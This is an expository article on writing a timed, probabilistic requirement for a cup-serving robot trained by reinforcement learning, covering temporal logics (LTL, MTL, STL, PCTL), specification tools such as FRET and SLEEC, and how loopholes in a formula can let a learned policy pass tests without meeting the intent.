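# Specifying that a service robot must offer a requested item in time: temporal logic, probability bounds and reinforcement learning

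## The cup-serving robot and the notions the requirement needs

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, such as what must never happen, what must eventually happen, and how soon one event must follow another. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to reason about programs, and roboticists now use it to specify what a robot must do. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns its behaviour by trial and error, so nobody programs its movements by hand. The two are used together when a robot's learned behaviour must meet a stated requirement, such as "the robot must offer the requested cup within 30 seconds in all but 5% of episodes."

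That sentence is too loose for training or testing, though it is clear enough in ordinary speech. It leaves open when the 30 seconds begin, whether a cup held just out of reach counts as offered, and which episodes the 5% refers to. Anyone who writes the requirement as a formula has to answer such questions, and a computer can then check the formula.

The robot is an invented example. A person at a table asks for one of several cups on a counter, and the robot has to find the right cup, grasp it and hold it out within the person's reach. Similar examples appear in published work. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a mobile robot on an office floor that may have to carry any dirty cup it finds to the kitchen, visit the kitchen every hour and keep off the epoxy floor.

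### Episodes, policies and traces

An episode is one run of the robot from a starting situation to a defined end. Here it begins with the person seated and the cups set out in some arrangement, and it ends when the person has taken the cup or after two minutes, whichever comes first.

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, including the angles of the arm's joints, where each cup stands, whether the gripper has closed on one, which cup the person wants and how long ago they asked. An action is a command, such as moving the arm a little to the left or closing the gripper, for the next control step. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so there are 300 steps in 30 seconds. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether the cup will arrive in time.

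The same action does not always have the same result. A wet mug may slip, or the person may lean forward as the arm swings round. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything that matters later. If it left out the time since the request, the policy could not treat a 28-second-old request differently from a fresh one. The model also assumes that the robot knows the current state, but a real robot relies on camera images, which do not show a cup behind the kettle. Tumova and colleagues count such partial observation among the reasons that guarantees are hard to give in real environments.

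Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode. At first the robot moves roughly at random, often in a simulator, and over many episodes the actions that led to high totals become more frequent. The designer chooses the reward. For the cup, a natural choice would be 1 point for an offer, minus 0.01 points for every second the person has waited.

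That reward encourages speed, but it includes neither the deadline nor the allowed failure rate. An offer after 29 seconds earns 0.71 and one after 31 seconds earns 0.69, though only the first meets the deadline. Suppose that under one policy the robot offers the cup after 25 seconds in every episode, so it never misses the deadline and always earns 0.75. Under another policy, it takes 10 seconds in nine episodes out of ten and 60 seconds in the tenth, when it fumbles a cup with a small handle. The second policy has an average wait of 15 seconds and an average reward of 0.85, so a learning algorithm that works properly will choose it over the first. Yet it misses the deadline in 10% of episodes, twice what the requirement allows.

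A better reward gives 1 point for an offer within 30 seconds and nothing otherwise. The average total reward then equals the fraction of episodes that meet the deadline. However, this reward still doesn't include the 5% requirement. Training raises the fraction as far as it can, but if it reaches only 88%, nothing in the reward marks that as a failure. The designer also has to write the deadline as an exact condition to define this reward.

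The smallest parts of such a condition are atomic propositions, basic statements about one moment that are either true or false. The cup example needs three: *request* (the person is asking for a cup), *holding* (the gripper has the requested cup) and *offer* (the robot is holding the requested cup out within the person's reach). A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. A proposition can become true or false without the robot doing anything. One example from Tumova and colleagues is "There is a cup on the table", which can become false while the robot stands still if somebody picks up the cup.

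The trace of an episode is the record of which propositions were true at each step. Tumova and colleagues, who call it a "word", first define it as a list that gains an entry only when the set of true propositions changes. On such a list, a robot that stands with the cup in its gripper for two seconds leaves the same entry as one that stands there for two minutes. Tumova and colleagues also mention the alternative of recording the true propositions at fixed intervals. A deadline in steps needs this version, because the number of entries then measures elapsed time.

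### Always, eventually, until, within k steps

The use of temporal logic on such records goes back to Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which adapted a tense logic studied by Rescher and Urquhart to reason about whether computer programs are correct. Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system should keep running, and its correctness depends on how it responds to each request. The cup requirement also concerns responses to requests. Pnueli defined a system broadly, as a set of states with an initial state and a relation of possible successors, and he included programs that drive robots. He concentrated on two sorts of property. Invariance means that something holds at every moment of every run, and eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another is sure to follow. He raised the question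 of whether a response comes within milliseconds or within ten seconds, but did not pursue it.

Henzinger (1991), in *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, took up that question. He defended the need for a theory of deadlines against the objection that a slow program can simply be run on a faster machine. He argued that the most important real-time systems operate in surroundings whose speed the engineer does not control. The cup robot is an example, since much of its half minute goes into moving an arm near a person, and a faster processor does little to shorten that movement.

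Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace. With φ and ψ standing for any two formulas:

- G φ, "always φ": φ is true at this step and at every later one.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ is true at this step or at some later one.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ is true at this step or at some later one, and φ is true at every step from now up to that point.
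- F≤k φ, "φ within k steps": φ is true at this step or at one of the next k.

Many texts write □ for G and ◇ for F. Now suppose that someone reads the three propositions every 7.5 seconds. Five readings then span exactly 30 seconds. (The long step keeps the example small enough to check by hand; the robot itself runs on steps of 0.1 seconds.)

| Step | Time | True at this step | F offer | F≤2 offer | ¬offer U holding | G ¬offer |
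|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | request | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | 7.5 s | none | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | 15 s | holding | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | 22.5 s | holding, offer | true | true | true | false |
| 4 | 30 s | none (the person has the cup) | false | false | false | true |

At step 0, "eventually offer" is true because *offer* is true at step 3. "Offer within 2 steps" is false at step 0 because it covers only steps 0, 1 and 2, but it is true at step 1, where the window includes step 3. "No offer until holding" is true at step 0 because *holding* first becomes true at step 2 and *offer* is false at steps 0 and 1. The last column is the opposite of "eventually offer" in every row because "always not" means the same as "not eventually". LTL is usually defined over traces that never end, but this one stops at step 4, so "later" can only mean later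 in the same episode.

"Until" (U) requires its second condition to come true at some point. The formula ¬offer U holding is therefore false if the gripper never closes on the cup, even if the robot never holds out an empty gripper. Henzinger also defines a weaker operator, "unless", which is true even when the second condition never comes true, as long as the first lasts forever. An engineer who only means to forbid empty-handed offers would use "unless".

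Operators can be nested. The formula G(request → F offer) is true when every request has an offer at the same step or later, and Tumova and colleagues list it among the standard patterns for robot tasks. With F≤4 in place of F, the formula requires the offer to come within four of the long steps, that is, within 30 seconds. The trace in the table satisfies both versions. The page *Bounded Response* presents the timed version as a reusable pattern and gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of suspecting a malfunction. A single trace either satisfies or violates a formula of this kind, but the 5% concerns many traces, so expressing it requires a probability operator, such as the one in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL).

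### Why a deadline is a safety property

The 30-second limit makes "eventually" stricter and also changes the requirement from a liveness property to a safety property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The robot never offers a cup that nobody asked for" is a safety property, because no later behaviour can undo a wrong offer. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite prefix of a trace can violate it, because every finite prefix has some continuation in which the good thing happens. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, credits the precise definitions to Alpern and Schneider, who also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

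The formula G(request → F offer) has no time limit. If the person has asked for a cup and ten minutes or even ten hours have passed without one, the formula is not yet false, because the robot could still offer the cup later. It is therefore a liveness property. The formula G(request → F≤300 offer) sets a limit of 300 control steps. If *request* is true at step 0 and *offer* is false at every step from 0 to 300, the formula is false whatever the robot does at step 301, so it is a safety property. Henzinger explains that, for timed responses in general, the "bad thing" a safety property rules out is the time limit passing without the response.

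The argument tacitly assumes that time eventually passes the 30-second limit. Without that assumption, a record could have entries at 29 seconds, 29.5, 29.75 and so on, each halving the distance to 30 and none reaching it. If this infinite record contains no offer, the robot has failed, yet every finite part of the record could still continue with an offer in time. Computer scientists call such records Zeno behaviours. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) dealt with the problem by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. Under that condition, the deadline is a safety property. The cup robot meets the condition automatically because each control step adds 0.1 seconds.

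A tester with a stopwatch can show a violation of the deadline in half a minute, but no test, however long, can show a violation of "offer eventually" on a robot that runs indefinitely. The difference is less sharp when episodes end. If every episode stops after two minutes, "eventually" can only mean "before the episode stops", so the formula gains an unintended two-minute deadline.

Liveness is worth keeping even though nobody can wait forever. Lamport calls it useless in theory but useful in practice, because proving that a program finishes at all is easier than proving that it finishes by a certain time, and a program that never finishes will not finish soon enough. He also points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. For example, a robot that never moves spills nothing and never hands over the wrong cup. The deadline formula is an exception, because standing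 still for 30 seconds after a request violates it. It requires the robot to act, as a liveness property would, but a finite record is still enough to detect a failure.

Safety in this sense differs from freedom from injury. A robot that holds out the cup after 32 seconds violates a safety property without hurting anyone, while one that knocks the person's elbow on the way but presents the cup after 20 seconds satisfies it. Preventing injury requires separate conditions, some of which can also be written as formulas. For example, Tumova and colleagues mention the atomic proposition "The robot is at a safe distance from a human", and putting G in front of it requires it to hold throughout the episode.

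Tumova and colleagues name two uses for a formula, which are imposing requirements on behaviour and evaluating whether and how far behaviour meets them. For the cup robot, imposing the requirement can mean training on rewards derived from the deadline formula, or adding a component that blocks any action after which a timely offer would be too unlikely. Evaluating behaviour means recording traces of the robot and checking each one against the formula, which a small automaton called a monitor can do step by step. This check doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so it is useful when the policy is a network that nobody can interpret. However, if the same formula is used for both training and testing, the tests can miss a mistake in it. If the definition of *offer* accepts a cup held ten centimetres out of reach, the robot may well learn to stop ten centimetres short, and it will then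 pass every test that relies on the same definition.

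## Writing the deadline as a formula

### When the clock starts and what counts as an offer

The formula G(request → F≤300 offer) is as vague as the English sentence until *request* and *offer* are defined. Suppose the speech recognizer reports a request 1.5 seconds after the person finishes asking for the blue cup. If *request* becomes true only at the report, the robot can meet its deadline even though the person waits 31.5 seconds. If the recognizer misses the sentence altogether, *request* never becomes true, and the formula is satisfied even if the person waits two minutes. The cup robot's clock therefore starts at the end of the utterance. The 15 steps spent on recognition count toward the 300 because the person is waiting during them. The robot can misjudge when the utterance ended, so testers should mark the end on an audio recording.

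*Request* should be true for a single step. If it were true throughout two seconds of speech, from step 0 to step 20, G would apply the deadline to each of those 21 steps, and the earliest deadline would expire just 28 seconds after the person stopped speaking.

To offer a cup, the robot must hold the requested one within the person's reach for long enough that they can take it. Suppose that "within reach" means no more than 40 centimetres from the person's resting hand. The robot must keep the cup there for a second, because a cup that passes the hand on its way somewhere else would meet the distance condition for a moment. *Offer* is therefore true at a step if the robot has held the requested cup within reach at that step and at the ten steps before it. Because *offer* becomes true at the end of that second, the whole second must fit within the 30-second deadline.

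Under this definition, a person who takes the cup after half a second removes it before *offer* can become true, so a successful handover counts as a failure. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on handovers between robots and people, defines the physical exchange as lasting from the receiver's first contact with the object to the giver's full release. We can add that first contact to the definition, so that *offer* also becomes true when the person touches the requested cup within reach. The robot could still grip the cup for a minute after that, so the release needs its own formula, such as G(touch → F≤20 released).

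### From 30 seconds to 300 steps

At 0.1 seconds per control step, F≤300 covers 301 readings, the present one and the next 300. An event between two readings appears only at the later one, so the recorded delay can differ from the true delay by just under one step. Anyone who needs a strict 30 seconds can write F≤299. Nobody at the table will notice a tenth of a second, but if an engineer later halves the step to 0.05 seconds without changing the formula, the deadline drops from 30 seconds to 15.

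In G(request → F≤300 offer), the arrow limits the demand to steps at which *request* is true. At all other steps, the part in brackets is true automatically. Without the brackets, the formula would be read as (G request) → F≤300 offer, which requires an offer only if the person asks at every step of the episode. That never happens, so every robot would satisfy the formula. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives G(request ∧ F≤300 offer), which requires the person to ask at every step, so every robot would fail.

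Ordinary LTL has no operator for counting steps, so F≤300 offer abbreviates offer ∨ X(offer ∨ X(offer ∨ …)), where ∨ means "or", X means "at the next step", and X occurs 300 times.

### The same deadline in three languages

*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites several surveys in which LTL is the predominant logic for robot requirements, but three related logics fit the cup deadline better.

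| Language | The deadline | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| LTL over finite traces (LTLf) | G(request → F≤300 offer) | control steps |
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | G(request → F[0,30] offer) | seconds |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | G(r ≥ 0.5 → F[0,29] G[0,1] (0.4 − d ≥ 0 ∧ h ≥ 0.5)) | seconds |

LTLf uses the same symbols as LTL but defines them for traces that end, as every episode does. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. An LTLf formula translates into an ordinary finite automaton, which can serve as a simple monitor.

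MTL formulas attach a time interval to each temporal operator and are evaluated over time-stamped traces. F[0,30] therefore means "within 30 seconds" at any control rate, even if the steps vary in length. Tumova and colleagues describe MTL as a compromise that has explicit deadlines, as STL does, and still works with the discrete graphs and games that engineers use for LTL.

STL works on measured quantities. In the table, d is the distance in metres from the cup to the person's resting hand. The signal r equals 1 when the person makes a request, h equals 1 when the gripper holds the requested cup, and both are otherwise 0. The formula requires that within 29 seconds of a request, a full second begins during which the cup stays within 0.4 metres of the hand. It leaves out the early touch, which would need another signal and an "or". One advantage of STL is that the 0.4-metre limit appears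 in the formula, where readers can see and dispute it, rather than in the code of a labelling function. STL also gives a margin, called robustness, that can be used as a training signal. If the cup stayed within 0.35 metres during the best such second, the robustness is 0.05 metres. This margin is a distance, so it doesn't show how many seconds the robot had left.

Verification and synthesis for STL are generally undecidable, as Tumova and colleagues note, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. This is less of a problem here because a computer can always check a finite recording of a two-minute episode. LTLf is enough for most of the cup example, with STL for the parts where a distance or speed matters.

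### Requests that end badly

The plain formula assumes one request, made early, for a cup that exists. People are less orderly.

**A cancelled or changed request.** If the person says "never mind", the robot should be free to stop, which gives

G(request → F≤300 (offer ∨ cancel)).

Now a robot so slow that people give up after 25 seconds satisfies the formula. A policy trained on it might even learn to discourage people. If the formula accepted only cancellations in the first ten seconds, the slow robot would fail, but a robot that heard "never mind" later could avoid failure only by presenting a cup that nobody wants. It seems better to keep the simple version and count late cancellations separately.

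A person who says "no, the red one" after ten seconds cancels one request and makes another. If *offer* always refers to the cup the person wants now, the original deadline still runs and the robot has 20 seconds for the red cup. To give it a fresh 30, each cup needs its own propositions:

G(request(blue) → F≤300 (offer(blue) ∨ cancel(blue))),

with a copy for every other cup. A logic with variables could express "for every cup" once. Not every tool allows this: *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that FRET, NASA's tool for turning restricted English into formulas, does not support first-order temporal logic, which has such variables.

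If the person repeats the request for the blue cup after 15 seconds, before the robot has offered it, a single offer at 20 seconds satisfies both deadlines, and the repetition doesn't extend the first one. This is the right result for a repeated request, but if two people each ask for a glass of water, one glass would satisfy the formula for both. The propositions then also need a label for the person.

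Requests for different cups raise a problem of capacity. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds per cup, and somebody asks for the blue cup at the start and the red one 5 seconds later. The robot can present the red cup at 40 seconds at the earliest if it serves them in order, but the deadline is at 35. One remedy is to allow more time when an earlier request is still open:

G((request(red) ∧ ¬busy) → F≤300 offer(red)) ∧ G((request(red) ∧ busy) → F≤600 offer(red)).

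**A request 10 seconds before the episode ends.** Let the episode run from step 0 to step 1200 and the request come at step 1100. The 30-second window would last until step 1400, but the trace has no such step. In LTLf, the formula is false unless the robot makes its offer by step 1200, so the deadline shrinks to 10 seconds. An engineer could excuse requests that come too late:

G((request ∧ X³⁰⁰ true) → F≤300 offer),

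where X³⁰⁰ true means that at least 300 further steps exist. The excuse has a loophole. If an emergency stop ends the episode, a robot that stops itself after every request will satisfy the formula. A safer rule is to accept no new requests after two minutes but to keep recording until the last window has closed, even if the robot has stopped. The original formula then needs no change.

**A cup that is not there.** The robot should say so, and the obvious formula is G(request → F≤300 (offer ∨ told)), where *told* means that the robot has reported the cup missing. A robot that always claims it can't find the cup satisfies this one perfectly. The duty has to depend on whether the cup really is on the counter:

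G((request ∧ present) → F≤300 offer) ∧ G((request ∧ ¬present) → F≤300 told).

Here *present* must mean that the cup is actually on the counter, which testers can record when they set out the cups. If it meant that the robot believes the cup is there, a robot that failed to see the cup would not be required to offer it.

A robot that helps people dress faces a similar case when a garment won't move. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalized the requirement that such a robot "respond appropriately to avoid prolonged waiting" as two rules. When the task fails or exceeds its time limit, the robot must immediately register an exception and pause. Before it continues, it must notify the user and ask for input. Because the rules depend on a time limit running out, they cover unforeseen causes, but a cup robot that followed them would tell its user about a missing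 cup only after the full 30 seconds.

### What the robot must not do on the way

A robot could meet the deadline by throwing the cup, so the specification also needs conditions that hold for the whole episode, such as G ¬collision and G ¬spill. A limit on speed near a hand is easier to state in STL: G(0.3 − c ≥ 0 → 0.2 − v ≥ 0), where c is the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand in metres, v is the gripper's speed in metres per second, and the limits of 0.3 and 0.2 are placeholders. If *collision* included all contact, every successful handover would violate the specification, because the person touches the cup and pulls on it while the gripper still holds it.

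These conditions should have probability bounds separate from the deadline's. If an engineer joined them all with "and" and allowed the combined formula to fail 5% of the time, the robot could hit somebody in one episode out of twenty and still meet the specification.

Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2023), in *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration*, wrote an STL specification for a drone that brings tools to workers on a power line. The drone must always stay inside the workspace, avoid the towers and cables, and keep out of a box-shaped region behind each worker, so that it never approaches from behind. At some point in the 23-second mission, it must reach each worker from the preferred side and stay in the handover zone for 3 seconds. The planner found trajectories that met these conditions in simulation. However, the formula describes only the drone's position.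 Silano and colleagues assume that a separate controller handles the exchange, so a drone that hovered in the right place for 3 seconds but kept the tool would satisfy the handover condition.

### Exceptions: "unless" and "otherwise"

Many rules for care robots hold only in normal circumstances. Sinem Getir Yaman, Radu Calinescu and others developed the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) language for such rules, working with people from outside engineering. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for a home-care robot: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant, and names that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can look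 up at any time. The part after "unless" is called a defeater.

A rule for the cup robot might be: when CupRequested then OfferCup within 30 seconds unless contentsTooHot then WarnUser within 10 seconds. In temporal logic it becomes two formulas:

G((request ∧ ¬hot) → F≤300 offer) ∧ G((request ∧ hot) → F≤100 warn).

Both check *hot* at the moment of the request. This agrees with *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), where a defeater cancels the normal response if its condition is true when the rule triggers.

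"Unless" looks harmless, but logicians often read "A unless B" as "A or B". On that reading, "offer the cup unless it is too hot" permits the robot to offer a scalding cup, since an "or" is still true when both halves are. Chains of exceptions are worse. In an example from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that different ways of joining up the "or"s give formulas that aren't equivalent, and recommends "if … then … else" instead. For the curtains, one would test for distress first, then for undress, and apply the normal rule last. (The temporal operator "unless", which Henzinger uses as a weaker "until", is something else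 again.)

SLEEC also has "otherwise", which specifies what must happen if a response doesn't come in time. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visit the patient within the next 5 minutes. For the cup, "OfferCup within 30 seconds otherwise Apologize within 5 seconds" would be a considerate rule but a poor basis for the 5%, because a robot that missed every deadline and apologized each time would comply in every episode.

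Rules that look sensible separately can conflict. Calinescu and colleagues show this with two more rules for the home-care robot. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes. After finding a person on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes if the person assents, and otherwise must not call for 4 minutes. If someone falls and declines help, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by minute 3, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This protects a refusal for only one minute even when there is no fire, so making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban looks like the better repair. They also found that because an unconscious person cannot assent, the original rule forbade the robot to call for the person who needed it most. The revised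 ban applies only to responsive people, so the robot must be able to tell whether a person is responsive.

Such faults are common enough to justify an automatic check. In an exercise reported in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules, and the paper's tool found 40 problems in them. The tool looks for conflicting rules, redundant rules, rule sets that forbid something the robot is meant to do, and rule sets that still allow a harm someone has identified.

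The cup robot's requirements can also conflict. If it must keep still while a hand is in its path, and the hand stays there for half a minute, it can't meet the deadline. The engineer can add an exception for a blocked path or let such episodes count towards the permitted 5%. Each exception makes the requirement easier to meet, because excused episodes don't count towards the 5%. Exceptions are best kept for cases in which an offer would be wrong or impossible, and missed deadlines in episodes that are merely difficult should count.

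### Patterns and structured English

Most engineers never write formulas like these from scratch. They can start from a pattern, which is a tested formula with gaps to fill in. The deadline formula is the timed form of the response pattern. That pattern also has a probabilistic form, which puts a lower bound on the chance that the response follows. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes two collections of patterns. ProProST has eight patterns for probabilistic properties. The Property Specification Pattern Framework combines earlier patterns for real time and for probability, and its tool, PSPWizard, builds the formula from the user's choices.

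With FRET, engineers type a sentence instead of choosing from a menu. The sentence must follow a fixed order of fields: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. For the cup robot it could read:

Whenever request Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy offer.

From this, FRET generates a formula of the form G(request → F[0,30] offer). "Whenever" triggers the response at every moment at which the condition is true. "Upon" triggers it only when the condition becomes true, and the formula is longer:

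(request → F[0,30] offer) ∧ G((¬request ∧ X request) → X F[0,30] offer).

The second half detects a change from false to true between one step and the next, and the first half covers a request that is already true at the start. For a *request* that lasts one step, the two sentences mean the same thing, provided that two requests never come at consecutive steps. If the user leaves out the timing field, FRET defaults to "eventually", which sets no deadline. In a formula that counts control steps of 0.1 seconds, the interval [0,30] lasts only 3 seconds, so a 30-second deadline needs the interval [0,300].

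A probability goes directly before the timing: "Whenever request Robot shall with probability >= 0.95 within 30 seconds satisfy offer." In steps, the result is

P≥1[G(request → P≥0.95[F≤300 offer])],

where P≥0.95[…] is true in a state if the bracketed event has a probability of at least 0.95 from there on. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting the probability at the front of the sentence, so that it would cover the whole formula. They decided against it because a requirement whose condition rarely occurs would then be true with high probability even if the response always failed. Their placement fixes one reading of "all but 5% of episodes", and it is not the only possible one.

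Numerical deadlines are fairly rare in requirements that people write with FRET. The case studies in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* never used "within", although some releases of the tool may not have offered it. Chakraborty and colleagues used it in 10 of their 117 distinct requirements for the dressing robot, while 82 used "immediately" or "before". This may be partly because "immediately" doesn't require the engineer to choose a number. In the formula it means at the same step as the trigger, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the physical robot responds instantly.

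Structured English removes errors in notation but not in meaning. One requirement for the dressing robot was to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRET sentence, which requires only that the robot stop the feedback. Resolving unclear phrases took about 10 hours of discussion over 10 weeks with an expert on the dressing task.

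RoboCertProb is a similar language for robots whose control software is modelled as state machines in the RoboChart notation. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024) translate its controlled English into properties for PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov models. They argue that roboticists shouldn't have to write the underlying logic by hand, partly because the translation from RoboChart flattens the design's structure and adds states, which makes it hard to identify the intended state. PRISM treats a model as closed to outside inputs, so RoboCertProb lets the user specify inputs such as a person's request for a cup. Ye and Woodcock applied it to an industrial painting robot and to a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. A learned policy is a neural network rather than a state machine, so for the cup robot RoboCertProb would suit a supervising layer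 that decides when to search, grasp or report a missing cup.

### Where the 30 seconds come from

None of these languages helps in choosing the number. The requirements for the dressing robot used the word "timely", which Chakraborty and colleagues replaced with 30 seconds in some places and 5 time steps in another, depending on the situation. They based these limits on one expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. That is a reasonable start and more than many specifications offer, but one of the 30-second limits is for corrective action during dressing, so it is not evidence of how quickly a robot should offer someone a cup.

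A study of how long people will wait could supply that evidence. An operator would steer the robot remotely and present the cup after 10, 20, 30, 45 or 60 seconds, in random order. The experimenters would record whether the person repeats the request, gets up to fetch the cup or gives up, and ask afterwards whether the wait was acceptable. If hardly anyone repeated the request before 30 seconds and a fifth of the participants had done so by 45, the results would support a limit of 30 seconds. The study must time the wait from the end of the utterance, as the formula does. The robot should also behave during the wait as it would in normal use, because people may well wait more patiently for a robot that has said "coming" than for a silent one. The participants should resemble the users, since someone with a tablet already in their mouth will want the water sooner than a student in a laboratory.

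The robot's own record is a bad source for the deadline. If 95% of a trained robot's offers come within 41 seconds, writing F≤410 makes the requirement true without shortening anyone's wait. The robot's abilities still matter, since it can't meet a limit of 5 seconds if its arm needs 8 to cross the counter. But if the waiting study supports a limit of 30 seconds and the robot needs 41, it has failed the requirement, and the designers should improve the robot or tell users how long they will wait.

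## What "all but 5% of episodes" requires

Expressing "all but 5% of episodes" requires a probability operator, which comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced PCTL around 1990. They were interested in soft deadlines, which a system may occasionally miss. In one of their examples, which is close to the cup requirement, a system must provide a service within 2 seconds of a request with a probability of at least 98%.

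P≥p[…] refers to the probability starting from a given state, so P≥0.95[F≤300 offer] may be true when the blue cup is in plain view and false when it is behind the kettle.

The probability also depends on the policy, which the notation usually leaves out. According to *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM manual, a bound on an MDP must hold under every possible policy. No cup robot could satisfy the requirement on that reading, because one possible policy is to stand still. Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, use two versions of the operator. One is true if at least one policy reaches the bound, which only shows that the requirement is attainable. The other refers to a particular policy. The cup robot needs this second version because it will serve people using the policy it learned in training, not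 the best possible one.

### Per episode or per request

The operator can go in two places:

- Per episode: P≥0.95[G(request → F≤300 offer)]
- Per request: P≥1[G(request → P≥0.95[F≤300 offer])]

The per-episode formula requires that at least 95% of episodes contain no missed deadline. The per-request formula requires that whenever somebody asks, the chance of a timely offer from that moment on is at least 95%. The 5% in the English sentence is a share of episodes, so the cup robot has to meet the per-episode formula. FRET would produce the per-request formula, because it attaches the bound to the response. Of the 334 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected and expressed in FRET, 15 combine "whenever", a probability and "within". Another 84 have a probability and a time limit but no triggering condition, so their time limit runs from when the system starts. The two formulas are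 equivalent for a robot whose only request comes at the first step of an episode, provided every episode starts in the same state.

The per-episode formula is not a PCTL formula. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) explains that PCTL requires a P in front of every temporal operator. This makes formulas easy to check, because a computer can work from the inside outwards. It first finds the set of states in which P≥0.95[F≤300 offer] is true, then treats that set as a new atomic proposition. In the per-episode formula, F≤300 offer has no P of its own. Whether it is true depends on which trace follows, so no set of states can replace it.

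Adding the missing P changes the meaning. P≥0.95[G(request → P≥1[F≤300 offer])] requires that, in at least 95% of episodes, a timely offer is certain whenever a request is made. A robot that serves its one request per episode with probability 0.97 satisfies the per-episode formula but not this one, because a timely offer is never certain.

PCTL*, a larger logic due to Aziz, Singhal and Balarin, drops the restriction. Zimmermann uses it to express "99% of the executions answer each request eventually". This formula has the per-episode form but no deadline. The extra freedom adds little difficulty in practice, since PRISM accepts such formulas and Ye and Woodcock based RoboCertProb on PCTL*.

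A robot can satisfy either formula and fail the other. Suppose each episode contains three requests, and a robot meets each deadline with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It satisfies the per-request formula, but the probability that it meets all three deadlines is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so it fails the per-episode formula with almost three times the permitted failure rate. To pass, it would have to meet each deadline with a probability of about 0.983 (the cube root of 0.95), or about 0.995 if episodes had ten requests. The specification should therefore state how many requests an episode contains. Otherwise a supplier could make a failing robot pass by splitting each long episode into three short ones.

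Now suppose each episode has a single request. In 98% of episodes the requested cup is in view, and the robot offers it in time with probability 0.98. In the other 2% the cup is behind the kettle, and the probability drops to 0.40. The overall probability of an offer in time is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.968, so the robot satisfies the per-episode formula. It fails the per-request formula because P≥1 allows no exceptions, however rare, and a request for the hidden cup occurs in a state where the probability of an offer in time is only 0.40.

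This strictness is hard to live with, since every kitchen has some arrangement that defeats the robot. It also makes the result depend on how finely the model describes the kitchen. If the model records only that the cup is on the counter, it has one starting state with a success probability of 0.968, and the same robot passes. The per-episode figure is 0.968 in both models. One compromise is to lower the outer bound:

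P≥0.98[G(request → P≥0.95[F≤300 offer])].

This allows up to 2% of episodes to include a request whose chance of being met in time is too low. FRET always sets the outer bound to 1, so an engineer has to write this version by hand.

The per-episode formula has a weakness of its own, the vacuous satisfaction that made Mavridou and colleagues decide against it. Somebody might assume that this affects only robots that never respond, but it can also flatter a mediocre one. If 40% of episodes contain a request and the robot meets 88% of those deadlines, the remaining 60% of episodes satisfy the formula automatically, and the total is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.952. The cure is a conditional probability, which PRISM can calculate as a quotient:

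P=?[F request ∧ G(request → F≤300 offer)] / P=?[F request],

where P=? asks for the probability itself. Here the quotient is 0.352 / 0.40 = 0.88, a clear failure. For the cup robot, it is simpler to count only episodes in which somebody asks for a cup.

The share of all requests that the robot meets in time corresponds to neither formula, though testers may be tempted to report it. Suppose that in 90 episodes a person asks for a cup once and gets it in time, and in ten others the person asks eleven times and the robot misses one deadline. The robot has met 190 of 200 deadlines, or 95%, but only 90% of the episodes are free of misses.

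### The distribution of starting situations

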